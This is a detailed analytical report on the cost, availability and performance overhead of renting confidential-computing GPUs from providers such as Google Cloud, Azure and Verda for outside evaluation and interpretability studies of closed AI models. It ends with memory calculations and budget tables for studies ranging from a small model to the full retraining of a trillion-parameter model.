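Google Cloud and Azure customers first need quota. Under Google's 2025 instructions, customers request preemptible quota, which covers machines Google can take back. Google Cloud requires it for each GPU model in each region, plus a global allowance for GPUs in all regions. Google's three H100 zones are in different regions, so a group that wants to use whichever has a free machine needs three regional approvals and the global one.

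Minimum rental terms matter most for short studies. A two-hour benchmark on eight H200s uses 16 GPU-hours, but Phala's 24-hour minimum means paying for 192. On eight B300s, the 30-day minimum comes to 5,760 GPU-hours. A month is a poor fit for an evaluator with a finished test, but it may suit an interpretability team, which tends to choose each experiment based on the last result.

A researcher whose model would fit on two B200s still has to rent a whole node of eight from Verda. The researcher could use the other six to run more copies of the model and finish a benchmark of many independent questions sooner, but the extra copies don't help someone who is examining one answer at a time.

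Spot-machine interruptions are more inconvenient in confidential mode because each restart needs a new attestation and key release. They are tolerable for a benchmark, since the program can save each answer and resume from the last one.

Fine-tuning is harder to interrupt because a training run has to save its progress regularly, and each saved copy contains a modified version of the developer's weights. The software has to encrypt that copy before it leaves the VM, using a key whose use the developer controls. The two sides would also need to agree on this beforehand.

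Google Cloud's flex-start avoids sudden interruptions but limits each session to between ten minutes and seven days, and Google's instructions set the VM to delete itself at the end. The customer has to use part of the rental period to install the GPU driver, change two settings and restart the VM before the study can begin. Google also cannot move a running GPU VM to another host during maintenance, so it may have to stop even an on-demand RTX PRO 6000 VM.

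A group that cannot reserve a machine cannot promise a start date, which is especially awkward when two organizations have to work together. The developer's key service has to be ready when the machine starts, so if flex-start supplies a machine on Thursday instead of Monday, the developer's engineers need to be available on Thursday too.

Google offers its most flexible terms on the RTX PRO 6000, which a group studying a small model can book ahead in any of 36 zones. For a model that needs several GPUs, the practical choices are to rent one of Verda's eight-GPU machines, accept Phala's longer minimum terms, or negotiate privately.

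### Confidential capacity and the 2026 shortage

Confidential machines use the same GPUs as ordinary ones, and for most of 2026 customers struggled to rent either. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the ratings of GPU clouds that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on September 23, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" in the eight months since the last edition. SemiAnalysis was following 323 providers and had reviewed 77 of them. It rated Fluidstack "Unavailable" and described Nebius as able to charge "seller's prices".

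정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the hourly rent of the older H100 had risen by about 22% in the month to September 7. The article attributed the rise to companies that turned to the H100 because they could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips. Researchers were competing with these companies for the same hardware, since the H100 is the only confidential GPU that Azure offers and one of two at Google.

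SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a shortage of short-term GPU rentals and poor access to computing for everyone except the largest clouds and AI labs. It attributes the shortage to the way lenders finance GPU companies, which mostly assumes five-year commitments. That financing gives providers little incentive to rent an evaluator one node for a week.

The market seems to have loosened since September. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a "sudden overhang of supply" had appeared within a few weeks. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and no longer needed. The September description of zero supply is probably out of date, though rents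 have been falling for only a few weeks and the trend may not last.

None of these reports separates confidential capacity from the rest. Providers publish where a machine type is offered, but not how often it is out of stock or how long customers wait for it. The evidence therefore covers the scarcity of GPUs in general, but not of confidential GPUs in particular.

Confidential GPU capacity is scarcer than ordinary capacity in that fewer companies offer it, and in fewer places. Azure provides the cleanest comparison, with its confidential machine in 4 regions and an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores, the same memory and the same GPU in 28. The two largest gaps among NVIDIA-based offerings, at AWS and Oracle, fit this pattern. Google's RTX PRO 6000 machine is an exception, with confidential mode available wherever the ordinary machine is. This suggests that a provider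 can remove most of the geographic gap by building the feature into a whole product line, as Google did here.

It is unknown whether confidential H100s are harder to get than ordinary ones in the regions that offer them. A region could have ten confidential H100s or a thousand, and the queue might even be shorter because few customers ask for confidential mode. Repeated requests for single confidential and ordinary H100s in the same zones during the September shortage would have answered much of this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

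The recent surplus may not help confidential customers much at first. A startup subletting a spare server offers it as already configured, and if the startup is itself renting the server, it may not control the settings that confidential mode requires. Over time, idle machines could make providers more willing to do the setup work and to dedicate a whole node to one small job, because those machines would otherwise earn nothing.

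### Why a developer might accept only some hosts

A study needs the developer's agreement as well as an available machine, and a developer could reasonably refuse a machine that passes attestation. One reason is that attestation doesn't show who has physical access to the server. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, and academic researchers have since published attacks on confidential computing that depend on such access. Someone must therefore keep strangers and dishonest employees away from the hardware.

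Verda tells customers that someone who removed a server from its rack, or tapped its internal connections, would recover only encrypted data. The design should work that way under the attacks Verda lists, but this is a broader promise than NVIDIA makes. A developer with weights worth billions of dollars would want to inspect the site and its staffing before relying on such a promise.

The operator's general competence matters too. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, most of them "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports simple faults, including outdated software and wrong settings, that exposed information about other customers. Those affected included banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. In one case, the testers used two accounts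 they owned to show that one customer could run code in another's environment. They told the providers, and by publication each provider had confirmed a fix or the testers had verified one.

Confidential computing should limit the damage from many of these faults, because a confidential VM's memory stays encrypted even if an intruder takes over the host. SemiAnalysis tested ordinary configurations, so its findings don't prove that weights in a confidential VM at a neocloud are easy to steal.

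The findings still matter when choosing a host. A company that leaves software unpatched may also be slow to install firmware updates that fix flaws in the confidential hardware. Attestation reveals an old firmware version, so the developer can withhold the key, but then the study cannot run. A company that is careless with its network settings may also be careless about access to its buildings, though this is an inference that a developer could check with a visit.

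Nanos and colleagues also write that frontier labs renting from neoclouds take bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read access to its own systems. An evaluator who proposes a confidential VM on a host that someone else manages is asking the lab to give up some control over the machine. The encryption is meant to compensate for this, but the lab's security staff would have to be convinced that it does.

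Large companies have accepted outside hosts when the arrangement was big enough to negotiate. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI runs part of ChatGPT on Google Cloud, even though Google is a direct competitor. Google offers Gemini in preview on hardware at customers' own sites, where NVIDIA's confidential mode can protect prompts and fine-tuning data. The Gemini offer is encouraging for outside research because a developer is letting its closed model run in buildings it doesn't own.

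In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its more demanding AI features, to another company's data centers for the first time (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built the platform together to meet Apple's security requirements. It combines Intel TDX, confidential Blackwell GPUs, Google's own security chip and host software that the two companies opened to inspection. The RTX PRO 6000 machine that Google rents to the public has an AMD processor, so Apple evidently got a configuration that is not in the public catalog.

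An evaluator has no comparable bargaining power and will usually have to choose from the catalog. Microsoft and Google, the hosts a frontier developer is most likely to have vetted already, offer one GPU per confidential VM. The companies that advertise eight-GPU confidential machines are smaller, and a developer may never have dealt with them. For a large closed model, an evaluator might therefore have to persuade the developer to vet a new host, or persuade a large cloud to set up a machine it doesn't normally rent.

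## What confidential mode adds to the cost of an hour of work

Confidential mode can make a study more expensive because the provider may charge more per hour and the machine may get less done in that hour. Among the large clouds, Google charges about 10% more, and Azure charges nothing extra in the one region that allows a direct comparison. The loss of speed varies far more. Well-tuned software loses a few percent, while a test program that sent its operations to the GPU one at a time took 2.41 times as long. Interpretability code often works the same way, so interpretability researchers, who have the strongest case for confidential hardware, may also pay the most to use it.

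### The premium on the price list

A price difference counts as a confidential premium only if confidential mode alone explains it, so the two prices must be for the same hardware, from the same provider, in the same region and on the same rental terms.

Google's premium is the easiest to calculate because the company bills confidential mode separately for each part of the machine. Its one-H100 machine has 26 vCPUs (virtual processor cores), 234 GiB of memory and one GPU. At the on-demand rates that Google Cloud lists, the hourly surcharge is:

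26 × $0.0025498 + 234 × $0.000222034 + $0.979655 ≈ $1.10

The GPU accounts for 98 cents of this, and the processor and memory for only about 12 cents.

Google Cloud's *加速器优化型定价*, a price list for GPU machines, gives $88.49 an hour for the ordinary machine with eight H100s, or $11.06 per GPU. It does not list the one-GPU machine, but the cost-comparison site CloudOptimo gives almost exactly the same price per GPU for both machines in Iowa, at $8,076 a month for one GPU and $64,599 for eight. The surcharge for confidential mode is 9.9% of the $11.06 hourly price.

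Nobody can currently rent the confidential H100 on demand, so the spot and flex-start rates matter more than the on-demand rate. In the table, the one-GPU machine is assumed to cost an eighth as much as the eight-GPU one at those rates too.

| Google's terms for one H100 | Ordinary hour | Surcharge | Confidential hour | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand (not currently for rent) | $11.06 | $1.10 | $12.16 | 9.9% |
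| Flex-start | $4.79 | $0.51 | $5.30 | 10.7% |
| Spot | $4.51 | $0.44 | $4.95 | 9.7% |

Google discounts the surcharge by roughly the same percentage as the machine price, so the premium stays near 10% on all three terms. The premium in the spot row is the least certain because Google can change spot prices every 30 days. If the ordinary spot price fell to $2 and the surcharge stayed at 44 cents, the premium would be 22%.

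Confidential storage also adds a small cost. Google charges 20% more for space on one of its standard disk types when the disk's own confidential mode is on. For 1,000 GiB of encrypted weights, that adds about 2 cents an hour.

Google's list of confidential surcharges does not include the RTX PRO 6000 machine, which costs $4.50 an hour on demand without confidential mode. If Google applied the rates it charges for AMD SEV on other machines, the surcharge for the machine's 48 vCPUs and 180 GiB of memory would be about 40 cents an hour, or 9%. Google might also add a charge for the GPU, as it does with the H100, or waive the surcharge while the machine is in preview. A group planning a long study on these machines may want to ask Google what the surcharge will be.

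Azure sells its confidential H100 as a separate machine with its own price. In East US 2, CloudPrice lists both the confidential machine and the ordinary one with the same GPU at $6.98 an hour with Linux, so confidential mode adds nothing to the hourly price there.

The same comparison is not possible in Azure's other three confidential regions. The confidential machine costs $7.89 in Central US and South Central US, and $8.90 in the third. The ordinary machine is sold at neither price in any of its 28 regions, so in those three Azure either does not offer it or charges a different price, which could be higher or lower.

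Cloud Mercato, another tracker, identifies the $8.90 region as West Europe and lists the confidential machine there at $10.74. That matches CloudPrice's Windows rate for the region, so the higher price appears to reflect a software license rather than a premium for confidential mode. Cloud Mercato's one-year price there works out to 25% below $8.90 an hour, which supports $8.90 as the Linux rate. Windows adds $1.84 an hour to either machine, so Azure prices from different trackers are comparable only if they are for the same operating system.

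Confidential mode does not seem to add a premium under a one-year commitment either. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* lists the confidential machine in Central US at $7.89 an hour, or $5.92 with a one-year commitment, a 25% discount. The yearly prices in Cloud Mercato's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* imply the same discount on the ordinary machine.

The confidential version costs the same as the ordinary one, but CloudPrice lists it with no accelerated networking and 30,000 disk operations per second, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary version. Neither difference matters much once a model is in GPU memory, but a study that constantly reads small files from disk could run slower.

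In 2022, Microsoft cut prices on two families of confidential machines by up to 33% so that they would carry no premium per physical core (*Announcing price reductions for Azure confidential computing*). Those machines had no GPUs, but charging nothing extra for confidential mode on the H100 would be consistent with that policy.

### Price gaps that have little to do with confidentiality

Verda's premium for confidential mode is the difference between the $9.32 per GPU-hour it charges for a confidential B200 and its own price for an ordinary B200 on the same terms. Comparing Verda's price with Google's doesn't measure that premium, because the companies differ in their costs, terms and customers. Google rents ordinary B200s, also in machines of eight, at $8.06 per GPU-hour through flex-start and $11.28 in "calendar mode", which books machines for a future date. Verda's confidential price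 is 16% above the first and 17% below the second.

Rental terms affect the price much more than Google's surcharge does. An ordinary H100 in one of Google's eight-GPU machines costs $4.51 an hour as spot capacity and $11.06 on demand, about two and a half times as much. Google offers its confidential H100 only on the cheaper terms, so a researcher who can accept them pays $5.30 an hour, less than half the on-demand price of an ordinary H100. Google also charges $5.30 an hour per GPU for an ordinary H200 through flex-start, but only in machines of eight.

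Azure's confidential H100 costs $8.90 an hour in West Europe, 28% more than in East US 2. An evaluator who must keep data in Europe seems to pay this extra amount because of the location, since Azure's ordinary H100 also costs more there, at $8.38 in North Europe and $9.07 in Germany.

Rents can also change by more than the premium within a few weeks. H100 rents rose 22% in the month to September 7, about twice Google's surcharge, and have fallen since late November. A group with a flexible start date could save more by waiting for a cheaper month than by giving up confidential mode.

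### From hourly price to effective price

A premium of 10% means little if the job also takes twice as long. The effective price counts both:

effective price = hourly price × (time in confidential mode ÷ ordinary time)

The effective price of confidential mode is what it costs to do the work that the same machine would finish in one hour in ordinary mode. If confidential mode costs $5 an hour and the job takes 1.2 times as long, the effective price is $6.

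Studies often report lost throughput instead of added time, and the two percentages differ. Throughput is the amount of work done per second, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A machine that loses 39% of its throughput runs at 61% of its normal speed, so a job takes 64% longer (1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64). For small losses the two percentages are nearly equal, so losing 3% of throughput adds about 3% to the time.

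### Measurements on the H100

Chrapek and colleagues tested the pair of Azure machines whose prices match in East US 2. They ran Llama2 7B, a small open model, in the open-source program vLLM. The confidential machine's throughput was 4% to 8% lower, with smaller losses for longer prompts and more requests per batch.

The pattern makes sense if confidential mode adds a fairly fixed delay to each step. A bigger batch gives the GPU more computing to do per step, so the delay takes up a smaller share of the time. At $6.98 an hour, a loss of 4% to 8% makes the effective price about $7.27 to $7.59, even though Azure charges no premium.

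Google's machine did worse in a later test. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla, ran Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on the one-H100 machine in Iowa that Google rents to the public. They tested each model under two kinds of load, with and without confidential mode.

In one test, Wang and colleagues sent requests at a fixed rate. Ordinary mode processed 17.7% more tokens per second than confidential mode with the smaller model, and 21.1% more with the larger one. Confidential mode therefore takes 1.18 and 1.21 times as long, respectively, to process the same number of tokens.

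The server was badly overloaded in this test. Mistral-7B received ten requests a second, but completed only about 1.5 a second at the highest load in the other test, and users would have waited more than four minutes on average for the first token. That wait would be unacceptable for a chat service, but the load is quite realistic for a benchmark, because a researcher can submit every question at once and only cares when the last answer arrives.

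In the other test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished. The gap ranged from 11.5% to 20.2%. The larger model reached its maximum speed with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines as a starting point, then testing with the real workload.

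Google's surcharge and this slowdown compound. Through flex-start, a confidential machine costs $5.30 an hour, but it takes 1.18 to 1.21 times as long to do the same work. An hour's work on the ordinary machine, which costs $4.79, therefore costs $6.25 to $6.41 in confidential mode. That is about 31% to 34% more, although the hourly prices differ by only 11%.

The two studies do not show that Azure's confidential machine is inherently faster than Google's, because they used different models, loads and processors. Wang and colleagues did not name the program that served the models or measure where the time went, so the gap could come from Google's setup, Intel's TDX or the software. They also disabled Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. A more strictly secured setup might perform differently, although Secure Boot mostly affects startup.

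Small models may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 7B inside enclaves on Intel CPUs and estimated the cost from Google's spot prices. For single requests, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The CPU's cost advantage shrank quickly as prompts got longer and disappeared at batches of about 128 requests. CPUs could still suit a group that wants to try out an arrangement with a small model before paying for GPUs.

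### Where the time goes on a B200

Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed measurements, and the only ones here that cover several GPUs. They compared confidential and ordinary runs on one physical server, with the same disks, models and GPUs, and changed only the confidential settings. They also restarted the system between runs. An early run without these controls showed a 16% loss on a job that really lost 2%.

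Employees of a confidential-computing company wrote the paper, and the company benefits if customers believe the slowdown is small. The paper does report many unflattering results, including the 2.41 figure. Its headline figure, a performance loss of about 1% to 3% for running models, is more open to question because it applies to carefully configured software, including changes that the standard programs did not yet have.

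Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions. The processor sends the GPU a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because confidential mode passes each command through an encrypted channel. A model writes one token at a time, and every token can require hundreds of operations, so the extra 12 microseconds per operation add up.

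Software can avoid most of these submissions by recording the whole series once and replaying it with a single command. NVIDIA calls such a recording a CUDA graph. In eager mode, the processor instead submits each operation as the program reaches it.

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program to isolate this effect. It uses about 181 operations to imitate one step of text generation in a 36-layer model, but contains no real model.

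| One step of the synthetic program | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as one graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |
| Eager | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |

The paper estimates the added time as the number of submissions times about 12 microseconds. For 181 operations, that formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step, but the eager test lost 3.7 milliseconds, or roughly 20 microseconds per operation. The paper describes 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports about 31 per submission when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode. A researcher who uses the lower number to plan a multi-GPU study could underestimate the delay considerably.

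The same effect appeared in real software. With Qwen3.5-9B running in vLLM on one B200 at a batch size of eight, eager mode took 1.94 times as long under confidential mode. Turning on graphs reduced the ratio only to 1.50, because vLLM splits the recorded graph at every attention layer and so still makes about 185 submissions per step. Asad and Grunseid project that the penalty will fall toward 15% in larger batches.

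SGLang, another open-source program for running models, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode made the program wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sat idle between steps. With Qwen3-8B on one GPU, the unmodified program lost 34% to 39% of its throughput, so jobs took 1.52 to 1.64 times as long.

A patch that moves this copy to a separate worker cut the interval between tokens from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching ordinary mode. In a separate test with the patch, most runs lost less than about 1%, and the worst lost 6.5%. That test is weaker evidence for the patch because it used a model with 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Larger models take longer per step, so the same delay would have been a smaller share of the time even without the patch.

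Using more than one GPU adds the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic. On Blackwell, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by about 10% to 18%, and small writes took four times as long to arrive. How much this slows a job depends on the share of time its GPUs spend exchanging data.

In repeated tests on eight B200s, confidential mode slowed MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, by about 3% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. On four GPUs the slowdown was 1.5%, and the model ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed. Someone with a whole node could therefore get much more done by running two copies of a model this size, each on four GPUs, than by running one copy across all eight.

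The loss was greater for short answers, rising to about 14% when the model wrote only 256 tokens. Reading a prompt requires the GPUs to exchange a lot of data at every layer, while writing each later token requires little, so the overhead from reading is a smaller share of the total when the answer is long. Many benchmarks ask for only a multiple-choice letter or a sentence, so their losses would be at the high end. The same might be true of an interpretability study that feeds texts through a model only to record its activations.

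Dividing the model differently among GPUs can reduce the penalty from confidential mode. When part of each layer was split between GPUs, the penalty grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test of a larger model, each GPU handled the attention calculations for its own requests, and the penalty fell from 11% to 2% over the same range of prompt lengths.

Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs have to exchange data throughout. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200s. With bf16, a common 16-bit number format, confidential mode added 13% to the training time for the 41-billion-parameter model and 11% for the other. They therefore advise allowing 10% to 13% extra time for training. With 8-bit numbers, however, confidential mode added 24% for the 41-billion-parameter model. A team that fine-tunes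 a model in confidential mode should probably stay with bf16 unless it finds otherwise in its own tests.

None of these results covers Protected PCIe on Hopper. That mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so the NVLink slowdown should not occur, but submitting commands presumably still takes longer. Confidential mode could therefore slow training less on eight H200s than on B200s, but still slow eager-mode work on the H200s a lot.

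### The same hour at $9.32

Verda charges $9.32 per GPU-hour for a confidential B200, so that is the cost of an hour's work before any slowdown. The table uses the measured ratios to adjust that price for the slowdown.

| Work on B200s | Time relative to ordinary mode | Effective price |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, full graphs | About 1.01 | $9.41 |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | 1.03–1.04 | $9.60–$9.69 |
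| Synthetic program, recorded as one graph | 1.04 | $9.69 |
| Eight-GPU training, bf16 | 1.11–1.13 | $10.35–$10.53 |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 1.17 | $10.90 |
| Eight-GPU training, 8-bit | 1.24 | $11.56 |
| One GPU, vLLM with partial graphs, batch of eight | 1.50 | $13.98 |
| One GPU, unpatched SGLang | 1.52–1.64 | $14.17–$15.28 |
| One GPU, vLLM in eager mode | 1.94 | $18.08 |
| Synthetic program in eager mode | 2.41 | $22.46 |

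The difference between $9.69 and $22.46 comes entirely from how the software submits its operations. It is far larger than any listed premium and does not appear on any provider's price list. Verda rents B200s only in groups of eight, so the single-GPU rows assume that the researcher keeps the other seven GPUs busy. If they sit idle, the cost is eight times as high.

Each ratio compares confidential mode with ordinary mode running the same software, so it leaves out any slowdown from the software itself. In the vLLM test, the ordinary machine produced 1,772 tokens a second with graphs and 246 in eager mode. Confidential mode reduced the eager figure to 127. Moving from ordinary mode with graphs to confidential mode without them would therefore make a researcher's work run about 14 times slower, mostly because of the change to eager mode.

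Setup time also adds to the cost. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how long a confidential VM takes to start. If these steps and installing software take 15 minutes, they add 12.5% to the cost of a two-hour benchmark and almost nothing to the cost of a week of work. Loading the model weights adds less time. Data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in one of their tests and about 10 GB per second in others, compared with 51.6 GB per second in ordinary mode. Even at the slowest rate, filling a B200's memory takes less than a minute.

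### Why research code pays more

A company that serves a model to millions of people runs the same operations repeatedly, so it has good reason to record them as graphs, install the patches and fill large batches. Research code changes from one experiment to the next. An interpretability researcher may pause the model after layer 20 to read an activation, alter it, and see what the model then writes. Tools usually do this by running a few lines of Python between layers. A recorded graph replays fixed GPU operations and cannot stop to run that code, so the simplest solution is to turn graphs off and run the experiment in eager mode.

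These researchers may also work in small batches. A benchmark can process hundreds of questions together, while someone tracing how a model reached one answer may run a single prompt. Each step then involves little computing, so the fixed delays take up a large share of the time.

Moving activations off the GPU can slow a job as much as eager mode does. Suppose a job on an ordinary machine spends 10% of its time copying activations to the processor at about 50 GB per second. If confidential mode cuts that rate to 10 GB per second, the copying takes five times as long and the whole job takes 1.4 times as long, even if nothing else slows down. Saving only summaries computed on the GPU would avoid most of this slowdown, provided the researcher knows in advance what to keep.

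Confidential mode also disables profiling tools, which makes the cause of a slowdown harder to find. A researcher can see that an experiment is slow but not which GPU operation is responsible. They can work around this by first diagnosing the code in ordinary mode on a public model.

The 2.41 figure comes from a synthetic program with a small batch, and not all research code would approach it. The processor can queue operations ahead of the GPU, which mostly hides the extra delay if each operation takes much longer to run than to submit. The delay should therefore only slightly slow a large model processing long texts in big batches, even in eager mode. The penalty is likely to be worst when generating text one token at a time from a single prompt. A frontier-size model has more operations per token than the test program but also does more computing in each, so its ratio could be better or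 worse than 2.41.

Before committing to a large study, a group can measure its own ratio by running the same experiment on a small public model in both modes. One hour on each of Azure's two H100 machines in East US 2 is enough for this and costs $13.96 in total. The result would not carry over exactly to eight B200s or to a much larger model, but it would show whether the code is closer to the 1.04 case or the 2.41 case, and whether it is worth rewriting before the large study.

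## What a frontier-scale outside study would need and cost

Running a trillion-parameter model on one confidential node for three months would cost an outside team roughly $390,000, about two-fifths of it for engineers. Retraining all of that model's weights would in theory cost about $1 million, but no published offer includes confidential nodes connected in the way the job requires. Staff would account for most of the cost of a month of work on a small model, because the work needs so little machine time.

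Closed developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the figure of one trillion parameters is an assumption. It matches Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists one trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. All the weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may go through any expert.

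A closed frontier model could well be bigger than this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a newer open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Fitting the weights into one node

The weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, a trillion parameters need about 1 TB. The table shows how much memory each eight-GPU node would have left after loading them at different precisions.

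| Eight GPUs | Total memory | Left at 4 bits (500 GB) | Left at 8 bits (1,000 GB) | Left at 16 bits (2,000 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 140 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 128 GB | Does not fit |
| B200 | 1,464 GB | 964 GB | 464 GB | Does not fit |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1,804 GB | 1,304 GB | 304 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model is processing. In a test, the cloud company Vultr loaded GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, onto eight B200s at 8 bits. The model took 89.43 GiB and left 64.49 GiB for the cache (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). These figures are evidently per GPU, since eight times 89.43 GiB is 768 GB, slightly more than the 744 GB needed for the parameters alone. The cache had room for 691,392 tokens, enough for about 270 simultaneous requests with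 2,048 tokens of prompt and 512 of answer.

With the same setup, a trillion-parameter model would leave about 36 GB per GPU for the cache, roughly half of what GLM-5 had. If each token took the same space, the cache would hold about 360,000 tokens, plenty for most benchmarks.

Eight H200s leave much less room. Vultr's setup kept about a tenth of each GPU's memory free, and with that margin a trillion parameters at 8 bits would not quite fit. An engineer could shrink the margin, but at most about 12 GB per GPU would remain for everything besides the parameters.

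At 4 bits the weights fit easily on the H200s, and vLLM uses that configuration by default for Kimi K2 Thinking. Actual 4-bit files tend to take up more than half a byte per parameter, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Willison (2025) links to a copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, converted for Apple computers, that takes up 658 GB, which is more than eight H100s can hold.

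The developer decides which precision an evaluator gets. Rounding the weights changes a model's behavior slightly, so an evaluator should ask for the version the developer serves to the public. If the public version uses 16 bits, only the B300 node is large enough.

The B300 node can also run some models with well over a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB in its 4-bit format, according to the GPU cloud Thunder Compute. Eight B300s would hold it with about 740 GB to spare, and Dell's model catalog lists it for a B300 server. Thunder Compute concludes that the model needs several nodes, which is true of B200s but not of B300s. At 8 bits, Kimi K3 would need 2.8 TB, more than any node in the table has. With a tenth of its memory kept free, one B300 node can hold at most about 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or 4 trillion at 4 bits, before counting the cache.

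### Why full retraining needs several nodes

Some evaluators want to train a model further, for example to see whether a capability that the developer removed comes back. Updating every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program keeps several numbers for each parameter. With Adam, a standard optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), the usual count is:

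2 bytes for the weight + 2 for its gradient + 4 for a more precise copy of the weight + 8 for two running averages of past gradients = 16 bytes

For a trillion parameters this comes to 16 TB. A B300 node has 2,304 GB, so the job needs at least seven nodes. Seven would leave only about 2 GB per GPU for the activations that training also has to store, so eight is a more realistic minimum. The job needs at least 11 nodes with B200s and at least 15 with H200s.

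The study would need the nodes more for their memory than for their speed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Training Kimi K2 Thinking on a billion tokens, a large amount of data for a fine-tuning experiment, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. If each of 64 GPUs sustained 500 trillion operations per second, well below the B300's peak, the run would finish in under two hours.

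An evaluator with enough money could rent eight B300 nodes, each in confidential mode, if that many were available. Spending more on nodes doesn't help, because in confidential mode they would all have the same slow link.

A simpler optimizer would use less memory, but training still wouldn't fit on one B300 node. Even without Adam's running averages and the higher-precision copy of the weights, training takes 4 bytes per parameter, or 4 TB, which is 1.7 times the node's memory.

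A cluster may also leak information that a single node would not. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model. Encrypting the messages would not hide when they were sent. A developer might therefore want more research before allowing its weights onto several connected nodes, even if the connection were fast.

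A single Vera Rubin rack, with its 20.7 TB of GPU memory, would hold the 16 TB and leave 4.7 TB for activations. If a provider starts renting these racks in confidential mode, price would become the main obstacle to fully retraining a trillion-parameter model.

### What lighter fine-tuning changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

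W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, so together they contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Only these need gradients and optimizer state.

If the added matrices amount to 1% of the trillion-parameter model, a fairly generous allowance, they have 10 billion parameters and need 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. With the fixed weights at 8 bits, the total is 1.16 TB plus activations. This is slightly too much for eight H200s, but it leaves about 300 GB free on eight B200s and 1.1 TB on eight B300s. With the fixed weights at 4 bits, the total falls to about 660 GB, and eight H200s are enough.

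Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* announces LoRA training on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a managed service in private preview. Tinfoil (2026) reports measuring the overhead of confidential mode on several Hopper GPUs while working with Workshop Labs on post-training (training that follows a model's main training run) for Kimi K2 Thinking. If that job ran in a single Hopper VM, it can't have used 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so it must have used LoRA or another method that needs less memory.

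If a suppressed capability returns after light fine-tuning with LoRA, the evaluator has shown that the developer did not fully remove it. A negative result is less informative, because someone with a stolen copy of the weights might still recover the capability by retraining all of them.

### Three budgets

The budgets below cover a small model on one H100 for a month, a trillion-parameter model on eight B200s for three months, and full retraining on eight B300 nodes for a month. The first uses CloudPrice's listed rate of $6.98 an hour for Azure's confidential H100. The other two use Verda's on-demand rates, which come to about $54,400 a month (730 hours) for eight B200s and $69,600 for eight B300s.

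The remaining inputs are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own numbers:

- Idle time adds 15% to the rental. It covers setup, restarts and hours when the machine waits for people to approve code.
- Repeated runs add 25%, for experiments that fail or need checking. With idle time, this makes each rental 1.4 times its planned length.
- Storage costs $100 per terabyte per month. The small study uses 0.5 TB, the trillion-parameter study 10 TB and the retraining study 50 TB.
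- An engineer costs $20,000 a month, including overheads. The small study employs one for two months, the trillion-parameter study two for four months, and the retraining study three for four months.

| | Small model | Trillion-parameter model | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rental | $5,100 | $163,300 | $556,900 |
| Idle time | $800 | $24,500 | $83,500 |
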